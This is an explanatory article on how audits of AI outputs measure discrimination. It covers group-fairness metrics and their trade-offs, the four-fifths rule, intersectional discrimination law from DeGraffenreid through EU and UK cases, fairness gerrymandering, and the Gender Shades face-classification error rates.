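# Intersectionality and structural discrimination in audits of AI outputs

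## What group-fairness metrics measure

An output audit tests an AI system by examining the decisions, scores or text it produces, with or without access to its workings. Most output audits that look for discrimination compare groups. The auditor takes a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that discrimination law covers, and checks whether the system selects, rejects or misjudges one group more often than another. The resulting number is a group-fairness metric. Two bodies of thought, when applied to AI, begin as criticisms that these metrics are not enough. Writers on intersectionality hold that systems of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine, so analyzing one attribute at a time (a single-axis analysis) misses some of the harm. Writers on structural discrimination hold that institutions, rules and past injustice can together disadvantage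 a group even when no decision-maker is biased.

### Who audits, and with what data

Developers audit their own systems before release. Employers, banks and public bodies audit the tools they buy, or pay a specialist firm to do it. A growing number of US jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Academics, journalists and regulators also audit from outside, often with access only to the outputs. In the best-known outside audit, from 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of rearrest for US courts.

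To compare selection rates, an auditor needs to know what the system decided about each person and which group the person belongs to. To compare error rates, the auditor also needs to know what the right decision was, which researchers call the ground truth. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that establishing the ground truth is costly and that audit data are scarce as a result. In hiring, there is also no ground truth for rejected applicants, because they never do the job and nobody finds out whether rejecting them was a mistake. This is one reason why audits of hiring tools rely so heavily on selection rates.

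In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which call on employers to keep records showing how their tests and other selection procedures affect applicants by sex and by race or ethnic group. An employer with many applicants may keep these records for only a sample (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). If an employer keeps no records and a group is underrepresented in the job category, the agencies may infer that the selection process worked against that group.

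### Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration

Most group-fairness metrics share one form, which Himmelreich and colleagues write as

|m(G) − m(·)| < ε, for every group G.

Here m is a measure of the system's performance, m(G) is its value for the members of group G, m(·) is its value for everyone, and ε is a small tolerance. The system counts as fair if every group's value is close to the overall value. The meaning of fairness therefore depends on which measure the auditor uses for m, and three choices are common. In the formulas below, A is the person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), Ŷ is the system's decision, and S is the score behind the decision, read as the probability that Y is 1.

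Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Demographic parity requires that a member of group a have the same chance of selection as a member of group b. Its formula does not include the true outcome, so an auditor can check for parity without ground truth.

Equalized odds requires equal error rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

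Equalized odds requires a system to approve qualified people at the same rate in every group, and to wrongly approve unqualified people at the same rate in every group.

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it:

A risk score is calibrated within groups if, among people who receive the same score s, the predicted outcome occurs at rate s in every group. For two groups a and b, this means P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s for every score s, where Y is the outcome, S is the score, and A is group membership.

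About 70% of the men who receive a score of 0.7 should turn out to be positive cases, and so should about 70% of the women who receive that score.

A tool usually cannot satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all at once, because groups tend to differ in their base rates, meaning the share of members for whom the true outcome is yes. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group would repay a loan but only 40 in the second would. The lender's tool approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It approves 56 people in the first group (48 repayers and 8 defaulters) and 44 in the second (32 repayers and 12 defaulters). The approval rates differ, so demographic parity fails. The tool is not calibrated either, since 86% of approved applicants repay in the first group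 and only 73% in the second.

A better tool would not remove the conflict, unless it were a perfect one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for calibration and a version of equalized odds suited to scores, under which the people who are truly positive must have the same average score in each group, and so must the people who are truly negative. The lender's figures are enough to see why. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score must equal its base rate, 0.6 in one case and 0.4 in the other. Call the average score of the repayers x and that of the defaulters y, the same in both groups. Then

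0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 and 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4.

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the lender already knows for certain who will repay. Both conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system that nearly meets the conditions must be close to one of those two special cases. The result applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

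The dispute over COMPAS risk scores involved two group-fairness metrics, error rates and calibration. Angwin and colleagues found that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly labeled low-risk. Later analysts objected to the method and observed that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The two findings are compatible because the groups had different re-arrest rates and prediction was imperfect, so a calibrated score had to produce unequal rates of at least one kind of error.

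Mathematics cannot determine which metric an auditor should prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one. They remark that equal average scores are often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment, although statistical parity is a central goal or legal requirement in some settings. Himmelreich and colleagues object more strongly to demographic parity because it can reward decisions known to be wrong. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, it could approve only those 60 and 40 people. To equalize the approval rates, it would then have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would default. The defense of demographic parity is that it does not rely on recorded outcomes, which matters when the records result from unfair treatment.

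### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

In employment, the most widely used metric is the impact ratio, a relaxed form of demographic parity. It is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above 0.8.

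An invented example shows the rule at work. An AI tool screens 1,000 applicants for one job. Of these, 500 are men and 500 are women; 500 are white and 500 are Black. The tool selects 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women. By race the figures happen to be the same: it selects 52.5% of the white applicants and 47.5% of the Black applicants. (These are rates chosen for easy arithmetic, not head counts, since 52.5% of 500 is 262.5 people.)

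| Attribute | Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 500 | 52.5% | 1.000 |
| Sex | Women | 500 | 47.5% | 0.905 |
| Race | White | 500 | 52.5% | 1.000 |
| Race | Black | 500 | 47.5% | 0.905 |

The impact ratio for women is 47.5 ÷ 52.5 = 0.905, and the ratio for Black applicants is the same. Both are well above 0.8, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule on both axes. With the men's rate at 52.5%, the tool would fail for women only if their rate fell below 42%. The tool does not meet strict demographic parity, because the rates differ by five percentage points on each axis.

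The rule is a guideline for enforcement and has exceptions in both directions. Under the EEOC text, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The invented tool also passes the statistical test. With 500 people in each group and no underlying difference between them, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. With 5,000 people in each group, the same two rates would give the same ratio of 0.905, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. An impact ratio is therefore little help in judging the strength of the evidence unless the number of people behind it is also given.

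The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but do not apply to the federal statutes on age and disability. They also focus on the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. If that result shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to evaluate each step, so an AI screening tool with a poor ratio can escape scrutiny when later interviews even out the numbers. Exceptions include cases where the procedure helps perpetuate job assignments that began in earlier discrimination.

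The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI. The agency's 2026 agenda, however, projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines from January 2027. The National Law Review notes that the underlying statute remains unchanged. Auditors can keep computing the ratio whatever happens to the rule, because it is simple arithmetic.

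### Treatment and impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer marks down applicants for being women. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others, without sufficient justification. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even without any intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a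 Justice Department opinion hostile to how agencies have applied the doctrine, describes three steps in such a claim. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. European law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favorable treatment on a protected ground, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. These categories are close to the American ones but not identical, and direct discrimination in particular does not depend on a hostile motive.

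Group-fairness metrics are mainly relevant to disparate impact. A low impact ratio is evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact claim, but not for the other two. A high ratio does not rule out disparate treatment, because a tool could take an applicant's race into account and still select applicants of each race at the same rate. Leaving race out of the inputs does not guarantee equal results either. The scoring rules that Kleinberg and colleagues analyze do not use a person's group as an input, but they can still favor one group through other features that differ between groups.

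Even a complete set of these figures would not show the rate for Black women in the invented applicant pool or the cause of the five-point gaps. The table gives a rate for women and a rate for Black applicants, but the rate for Black women need not be anywhere near 47.5%, since many different combinations of rates for Black women, Black men, white women and white men would average out to the same four numbers. The gaps may arise because the tool gives weight to something irrelevant to the job, or because it accurately records differences in schooling, earlier employment or professional contacts that other institutions produced long before anyone applied. The impact ratio is 0.905 in either case. Calibration and equalized odds do not identify the cause either, because they treat the recorded outcome as the truth. The outcome that COMPAS predicts, for example, is a new arrest, which depends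 on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant does.

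## Intersectionality in theory and in discrimination law

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

An employer may hire many women and many Black workers and still hire almost no Black women. This possibility came before a court when five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its assembly plant in St. Louis. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against them in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div* (1976), which is now the standard example in writing on intersectionality.

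The women's complaint depended on the plant's hiring history. General Motors kept all women off the assembly line there until May 1970, on the grounds that Missouri law limited women to a nine-hour day and sending them home early could disrupt production. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none was Black. The only Black woman at the plant before 1970 was a janitor. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid people off in reverse order of hiring, as its agreement with the union required. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) writes in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The five women said they would have applied between 1965 and 1967 had the company not discriminated, so the "last hired, first fired" rule prolonged the effects of the earlier exclusion.

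The district court would consider claims of race discrimination, sex discrimination, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. When they answered that theirs was not purely a race claim, the court replied that Congress had not meant to give Black women greater standing than Black men, and it foresaw new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

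In 1977 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Missouri and neighboring states, also ruled against the women, but for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just held, in *Teamsters v. United States*, that the Civil Rights Act protects ordinary seniority systems even when they perpetuate discrimination from before the Act. That rule would also have defeated a claim by Black men over the same layoffs. The Eighth Circuit said it did not entirely share the district court's reasoning, and it wanted the race claim reconsidered. *Lam's Legacy*, a law review note on later cases, overstates the decision when it says the Eighth Circuit affirmed the view that Black women are not a special class.

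### Crenshaw's argument

Crenshaw coined the term intersectionality in her 1989 article. She starts from the premise that courts, and much of feminist and antiracist politics, treat race and sex as separate axes. She finds that this habit rests on the assumption that discrimination occurs when a person or a procedure singles out a category and disadvantages everyone in it. Under that assumption, differences within a category count against a claim of discrimination, so an employer that promotes white women would not be discriminating against women, and one that promotes Black men would not be discriminating against Black people.

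Crenshaw also argues that courts tend to ask whether a person would have fared better "but for" her race or her sex. A white woman can often say yes because only her sex counts against her, and a Black man often can because only his race does. A Black woman often cannot, since removing one disadvantage would leave the other. Crenshaw infers that white women's experience has come to define sex discrimination and Black men's experience to define race discrimination, so the law protects Black women only where their own experience resembles one or the other. White men do not seem to face this difficulty. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination also relies on a combination of race and sex, but Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for combining them.

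In two other cases in the article, courts seem to make the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held at least 70% of the company's first-level supervisory posts and Black women never more than 2.2%. The Ninth Circuit would not let Moore represent all the women at the company because she had complained of discrimination "only as a Black female", so she could not use the statistics on women as a whole. The figures for Black women alone were so small that promoting two of them would have brought the company up to the expected number. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women proved extensive race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the courts did not let them represent Black men, who received no share of the remedy.

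Crenshaw concedes that her criticisms look inconsistent. She faults one court for treating Black women as the same as other women, and two more for treating them as too different. She replies that the criticisms would be inconsistent only if discrimination against Black women always took one form. Sometimes it resembles what white women face and sometimes what Black men face, and often Black women suffer both. At other times they suffer discrimination specifically as Black women, which is not the sum of the two. She compares this discrimination to an accident at a crossroads, where the cars may have come from any direction or from several at once. She concludes that adding Black women to the existing categories will not solve the problem, because lawmakers, judges and activists built those categories around other people's experience.

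The article interprets a handful of cases and does not measure how often courts fail in this way. Crenshaw cites decisions that went the other way. *Lam's Legacy* reports that workers who allege intersectional discrimination lose 96% of their cases, while those who allege discrimination on a single ground lose 73%. These figures appear to come from a 2009 study by the legal scholar Minna Kotkin, who sampled rulings made without a full trial and compared claims on several grounds with discrimination claims in general. People with weak cases may plead every ground they can, so hostility to combined claims may not explain the whole gap.

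### Subgroup harm or an analysis of power

Most AI researchers have taken one idea from this literature, that auditors should examine subgroups such as Black women as well as women and Black people. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, describes the dominant view in computer science as holding that a system is intersectionally fair if some chosen statistic, usually the selection rate, is about equal across all the subgroups that the protected attributes define. Kong, a philosopher, considers this a narrow reading of intersectionality or even a misreading. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of AI fairness research, takes up the same complaint.

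The broader reading of intersectionality predates the word. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists, wrote that racial, sexual and class oppression were "interlocking" systems that together shaped Black women's lives. The sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge likewise hold that intersectionality has included attention to social structures from the beginning, and they treat it as a guide to political practice as well as a method of inquiry. For Sumi Cho, Crenshaw and Leslie McCall, an analysis is intersectional because of how it approaches "the problem of sameness and difference and its relation to power". On this view, institutions help to create categories such as "Black" and "woman" and to decide what follows from belonging to them, and both the categories and their consequences can change with the setting.

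Kong illustrates the difference with commercial face-analysis systems that made the most errors on darker-skinned women. On the narrow reading, the fault is an unequal error rate, which a developer might fix with more pictures of Black women. The broad reading also requires an explanation of why the pictures were missing. Kong offers one that does not depend on anyone intending harm: crowdworkers may unthinkingly take white or male faces as typical, engineering teams have few Black women, and the labor market leaves the crowdworkers too badly paid and too insecure to question their instructions.

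The readings can also differ on what counts as a fair result. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, where Black women are very rare. If the program admits a third of each group, it takes ten men and one woman. Kong argues that this preserves the imbalance, and that fairness may require the program to admit two of the women or all three. Many people would reject that conclusion, and since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, a US university could not lawfully set a higher rate by race. The example shows that favoring equal rates across subgroups is itself a moral position, which the broad reading does not automatically imply.

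Crenshaw's original article supports both readings. The passage on harms that Black women suffer "as Black women" supports a search for subgroup disparities. Elsewhere she objects that discrimination law only removes race and sex from decisions it otherwise presumes fair, and does little to improve the conditions of the people affected. An auditor can test for subgroup disparities with outcome data, but assessing her objection requires knowledge of the institution that uses the system and the people who built it.

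### Sequential, multiple and intersectional discrimination

Even within the narrow reading, a person who belongs to several disadvantaged groups can face discrimination in more than one way. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, distinguish three patterns that AI researchers often conflate.

Sequential discrimination consists of separate single-axis incidents over time, on the same ground or on different ones. For example, a firm might refuse a woman a promotion because of her sex and dismiss her ten years later because of her age.

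Multiple discrimination, also called additive discrimination, occurs when each attribute brings a separate disadvantage. If a lender takes 10 points off an applicant's score for being a woman and 10 for belonging to a minority religion, a woman of that religion loses 20 points. She is worse off than anyone else, but two ordinary complaints, one about sex and one about religion, would together cover her whole loss.

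Kanubala and Valera use "intersectional discrimination" in a strict sense, for discrimination that arises from the combination of attributes itself. The lender might deduct nothing for sex or religion alone, but 20 points for being a woman of the minority religion. A woman who lost those points could not attribute the loss to sex or religion alone. Statisticians use the term "interaction" for the part of an effect that the separate effects leave unexplained. If the lender penalizes each attribute and adds a further penalty for the combination, Kanubala and Valera call this compounded discrimination.

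Real cases are harder to classify. Kanubala and Valera illustrate the intersectional type with a 2020 study by the economist Doris Weichselbaumer, in which women with Turkish names received fewer interview invitations than women with German names, and fewer still if they wore a headscarf. But separate penalties for a Turkish name and a headscarf, added together, would produce the same ranking. The comparisons are also all between women, so they can't show whether sex made a difference. Crenshaw's own usage is broader than the strict definition. She counts the double burden of racism and sexism among the experiences that single-axis law handles badly, whether or not the combination has any further effect.

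### Kong's dilemma

An auditor must choose which subgroups to examine, and Kong argues that every choice has problems. If the auditor checks every combination of n attributes with two values each, there are 2ⁿ subgroups, so 30 attributes give more than a billion, most of them with few members or none. Dividing far enough leaves only individuals, and a demand for equal treatment of individuals is no longer specifically about Black women. Critics of intersectionality call this the infinite regress.

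If the auditor stops subdividing groups at some point, the groups beyond that point go unexamined, just as Black women do when an auditor checks race and sex only separately. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues named the fault in such separate checks "fairness gerrymandering", and Kong thinks that any stopping point repeats it. In one of her examples, a hiring tool trained on a company's past employees learns to mark down Asian men who are US citizens and attended West Coast universities, because few such men had done well at the company. The auditor must decide whether these men are a group in need of protection or the pattern is a coincidence, and cannot do so from the data alone.

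One reply is to consider only the attributes that the law protects. Kong answers that the law can lag behind. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent, and an auditor who followed the law a generation ago would have ignored both. Kearns and colleagues offer a more technical reply, which is to check only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics. Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of the exclusion that the audit is meant to find. Some groups are missing from the data altogether. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar who is nonbinary, describes airport body scanners whose operators must press a button for "male" or "female" before each scan. An auditor cannot compare the false-alarm rate for nonbinary travelers with anyone else's if the system does not record which travelers are nonbinary.

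Defenders of intersectionality have also denied that the regress arises at all. In *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory* (2022), Kong argues that the critics imagine identity as a string of beads, in which "woman" is one bead, "Asian" is another, and each new bead splits the group further. She replies that, in practice, what it means to be Asian in the United States changes with circumstances, such as the rise in anti-Asian hostility during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that people build alliances across the supposed divisions. This defense of the theory is reasonable, but it does not help auditors much, because they have to sort their data into fixed categories whatever identity is really like.

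The charge that the choice of subgroups is arbitrary seems weaker than Kong suggests. A choice is arbitrary if nobody can give a reason for it, but there are often reasons, such as a trade's history of exclusion, complaints from a particular group of applicants, or earlier findings about similar tools. People can still dispute the choice, as Kong says, but they can also dispute the choice between error rates and selection rates.

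The judge in *DeGraffenreid* had much the same worry when he wrote of permutation and combination. Courts have less reason for it than auditors do, because a court hears from one person, or a few, about what happened to them and does not have to list the subgroups in advance. Even so, a federal court in Washington ruled in *Judge v. Marsh* (1986) that a worker could add only one further characteristic to a claim, because it feared that the possible combinations would otherwise multiply.

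### Combined claims in the United States

US appeals courts began to accept claims of combined race and sex discrimination within a few years of *DeGraffenreid*. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a community agency in Houston and applied several times for promotion. Every post went to a man or to a woman who was not Black, and the last went to a Black man. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Ass'n* (1980), the Fifth Circuit rejected her race claim because the successful candidate was Black. The trial court had rejected her sex claim partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory posts. But the Fifth Circuit held that an employer should not escape liability for discrimination against Black women by showing that it treats Black men and white women fairly. It relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employment discrimination because of "race,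 color, religion, sex, or national origin", and read the "or" to cover any or all of these grounds.

In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), the Ninth Circuit went further and cited Crenshaw. Maivân Clech Lâm, a Vietnamese woman, had applied to direct a program in Pacific and Asian law. There was evidence that one professor on the hiring committee had trouble dealing with women and had tried to pay Asian scholars less than American ones, and that another thought the director should not be a woman. The trial court dismissed much of this evidence because the committee had looked favorably on an Asian man and a white woman. The Ninth Circuit reversed, criticizing the lower court's "almost mathematical treatment" of racism and sexism as separate quantities. It held that bias against Asian women can exist where there is none against Asian men or white women.

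*Lam's Legacy* finds that lower courts in the Ninth Circuit have made little use of this ruling in the 30 years since, and have often disregarded it. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether Title VII allows intersectional claims. California's SB 1137, in force since January 2025, amends the state's employment, education and public-accommodation statutes to forbid discrimination based on any combination of protected characteristics. The legislature declared that it meant to affirm *Lam*.

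Courts have also heard combined claims as "sex-plus" claims, which involve sex together with another characteristic. The Supreme Court allowed one in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), where the employer hired men with pre-school children but refused to hire women with pre-school children. Law Week Colorado's *10th Circuit Says Title VII Allows “Sex-Plus-Age” Claims* points out that the second characteristic need not be one that Title VII protects. *Jefferies* itself drew on this line of cases. *Lam's Legacy* criticizes the approach for making sex the main ground and race an addition, as though a Black woman's race were secondary to her sex.

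Age raises a further difficulty because it falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Gorzynski v. JetBlue* (2010), the Second Circuit declined to create a combined claim for an older woman because she already had enough evidence to go to trial on age alone. According to the National Law Review's *Do Federal Civil Rights Laws Prohibit Discrimination Based on Sex and Age*, many courts have also read the age statute to mean that an age claim fails if any other reason, even sex, played a part in the decision. An older woman could therefore damage her age claim by saying that her sex also counted against her. The Supreme Court said in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that a "but-for" cause need not be the only cause, which ought to remove the difficulty, but lower courts have been slow to apply this to age claims.

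The Tenth Circuit's *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020) was the first federal appeals ruling to accept sex-plus-age claims under Title VII. Eight women and one man sued after a company bought a Colorado casino and soon laid off many of its staff. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, filed a brief supporting the women's right to bring such claims. The court agreed, relying on the statement in *Bostock* that courts should focus on individuals rather than groups (HR Dive, 2020). It revived the women's disparate-impact claim under Title VII and both claims under the age statute, but upheld the dismissal of their disparate-treatment claim under Title VII.

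### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a much stricter approach in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a retired lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The college's scheme paid one only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Parris had turned 60 in 2006, but Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until January 2011. No gay man or lesbian born before 1951 could have met the condition under Irish law. Younger gay employees and heterosexual employees of any age could meet it.

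Kanubala and Valera call the case a clear example of intersectional discrimination, but Parris lost. The Court examined each ground separately. It found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because EU law let Ireland decide whether and when to recognize same-sex partnerships, and the pension rule applied to everyone alike. It found no unlawful age discrimination, because an EU directive lets occupational pension schemes set age conditions. It then held that combining grounds creates no new category of discrimination where neither ground establishes discrimination by itself. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had urged it to take the combination into account. The ruling still allows additive claims in EU law, since each part can succeed alone, but it rules out strict intersectional claims. The reasoning is open to criticism because Parris's separate claims failed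 on an exemption and a limit on EU powers, and neither shows that age and sexual orientation had no joint effect on him.

EU legislators have since recognised intersectional discrimination, but only in pay. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines it as discrimination based on a combination of sex and any other ground that the EU's race and employment equality directives protect. Its preamble says that courts should be able to take the combination into account when they choose a comparator or set compensation. Because sex must be one of the grounds, the definition would not have helped Parris. The directive also says that the definition does not oblige employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. An employer can therefore comply with its reporting duties and still have no figures for, say, women of a particular ethnic group.

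Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Dutch government had already announced that it would miss this deadline and aim for January 2027. A worker generally cannot rely on a directive against a private employer until national law gives effect to it.

Section 14 of the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 would allow a claim for less favorable treatment because of a combination of two protected characteristics, without requiring the claimant to prove discrimination on either one separately. The government decided in 2011 not to bring the section into force. In 2025 a later government asked for evidence on how to strengthen protection against combined discrimination, but section 14 is still not in force. Meanwhile, tribunals follow *Bahl v. Law Society* (2004), in which the Court of Appeal required separate findings on race and sex in a case brought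 by an Asian woman. Even if it were in force, section 14 would cover only direct discrimination, so it would not reach a neutral screening rule that excluded far more Black women than others.

Since 1998, Canada's federal Human Rights Act has provided that a discriminatory practice includes one based on "the effect of a combination of prohibited grounds". The wording does not limit the number of grounds or require any of them to be enough on its own, and the reference to effects covers neutral rules as well as deliberate treatment.

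### Comparators and proof

A right to bring a combined claim does not guarantee that anyone can prove it. Discrimination cases usually turn on a comparator, a person in a similar position who lacks the protected attribute and fared better. With two attributes there are several candidates, and each supports a different conclusion. For a Black woman, the possibilities are these:

| Comparator | What they share with her | What worse treatment of her suggests |
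|---|---|---|
| White woman | Sex | Race played a part |
| Black man | Race | Sex played a part |
| White man | Neither | Race, sex or the combination played a part |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the combination. A court would need to know how the employer treats all four groups, and many workplaces have too few similar employees to show this. Legal systems use different shortcuts. Under *Jefferies* and *Lam*, an employer cannot defeat the claim merely by pointing to a Black man or a white woman whom it treated well. Section 14 of the UK Act would compare the claimant with someone who has neither characteristic. This is the easiest comparison for her to win, but it cannot distinguish an intersectional case from an ordinary one.

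A strict rule on comparators can defeat a claim that the law allows in principle. The employment law firm Seyfarth Shaw explains in *Age and Sex Plus Discrimination Claims Against Casino Highlight Considerations* that the disparate-treatment claim under Title VII in *Frappied* failed because the women had not compared their treatment with that of older men alone. Their theory required separate figures for older men, which their complaint did not give. If a casino dismisses older women more often than everyone else combined, the reason might be age, and older men might be dismissed just as often.

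Some claimants do not face this difficulty. LCW's *Ninth Circuit Finds Triable Discrimination Claim* (2025) describes the case of Dawn Lui, a Chinese American postmaster whom the US Postal Service replaced with a less experienced white man. Her replacement differed from her in both race and sex, so the comparison supported a claim of either race or sex discrimination. If the job had gone to a white woman or an Asian man, her case would have been more like Lâm's.

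Small group sizes are a separate obstacle. A disparate-impact claim needs enough people to distinguish a difference from chance, and every added attribute shrinks the group. Moore's case failed partly for this reason, since two promotions would have closed the gap. Her evidence would have been much stronger if the court had let her use the figures for all women, but these would have diluted any disadvantage specific to Black women. Claims of deliberate discrimination do not depend on statistics in the same way, but they need evidence of motive, and a hostile remark may not clearly reflect a single kind of bias. *Lam's Legacy* gives the example of an Asian woman whose supervisor calls her "condescending". A court that considers only race discrimination may exclude the remark because it does not mention race, even if the supervisor would not have said it to an Asian man or a white woman.

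An auditor with access to an AI screening tool can create the comparators for an intersectional claim by submitting the same application under names that suggest a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Most litigants cannot do this, because an employer cannot rerun its past decisions with a different applicant. However, the test does not measure how many real applicants the tool has turned away. To find that out, the auditor needs records of actual Black women who applied, and there may be very few of them.

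## Extending fairness metrics to combinations of attributes

### Four subgroups in one pool

Suppose that the 1,000 applicants in the invented pool divide evenly into four subgroups, and that the AI tool selects them at these rates:

| Subgroup | Applicants | Selection rate | Ratio to the best-treated subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 250 | 55% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 250 | 55% | 1.000 |
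| White men | 250 | 50% | 0.909 |
| Black women | 250 | 40% | 0.727 |

Women and Black applicants still average 47.5%, and men and white applicants 52.5%, so both single-axis ratios remain 0.905 and the tool passes the four-fifths rule on each axis. But Black women's ratio is 0.727, well below 0.8. Their low rate does not show up in the averages because white women raise the figure for women and Black men raise the figure for Black applicants.

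With the same four averages, the rate for Black women could be anything from 0% to 90%. At the bottom of that range, the tool would select no Black women, 10% of white men, and 95% of both white women and Black men.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the most extreme case of the problem, which it names after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one side. A hypothetical tool selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four subgroups are equal in size, it selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants. The impact ratios for sex and race are therefore both 1.000, although the tool selects no Black women or white men. This can happen unintentionally, because training a tool to equalize selection rates by sex and by race separately does nothing to discourage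 it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

### Gender Shades and a later test of face recognition

The best-known demonstration on commercial products is by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were of little use for comparing subgroups. In one US government benchmark, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. The programs mislabeled these shares of each group:

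| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

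A single-axis audit would already have found large gaps, so this is not gerrymandering in the strict sense. But such an audit would not have shown where the errors were concentrated. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people, and nearly all of those errors were on women. The program did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so the 16.5% figure alone would wrongly suggest a general difficulty with dark skin.

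The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people of many skin tones. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and no other subgroup's rate exceeded 5.7%. They did not establish the cause, but skin color itself may matter less than facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

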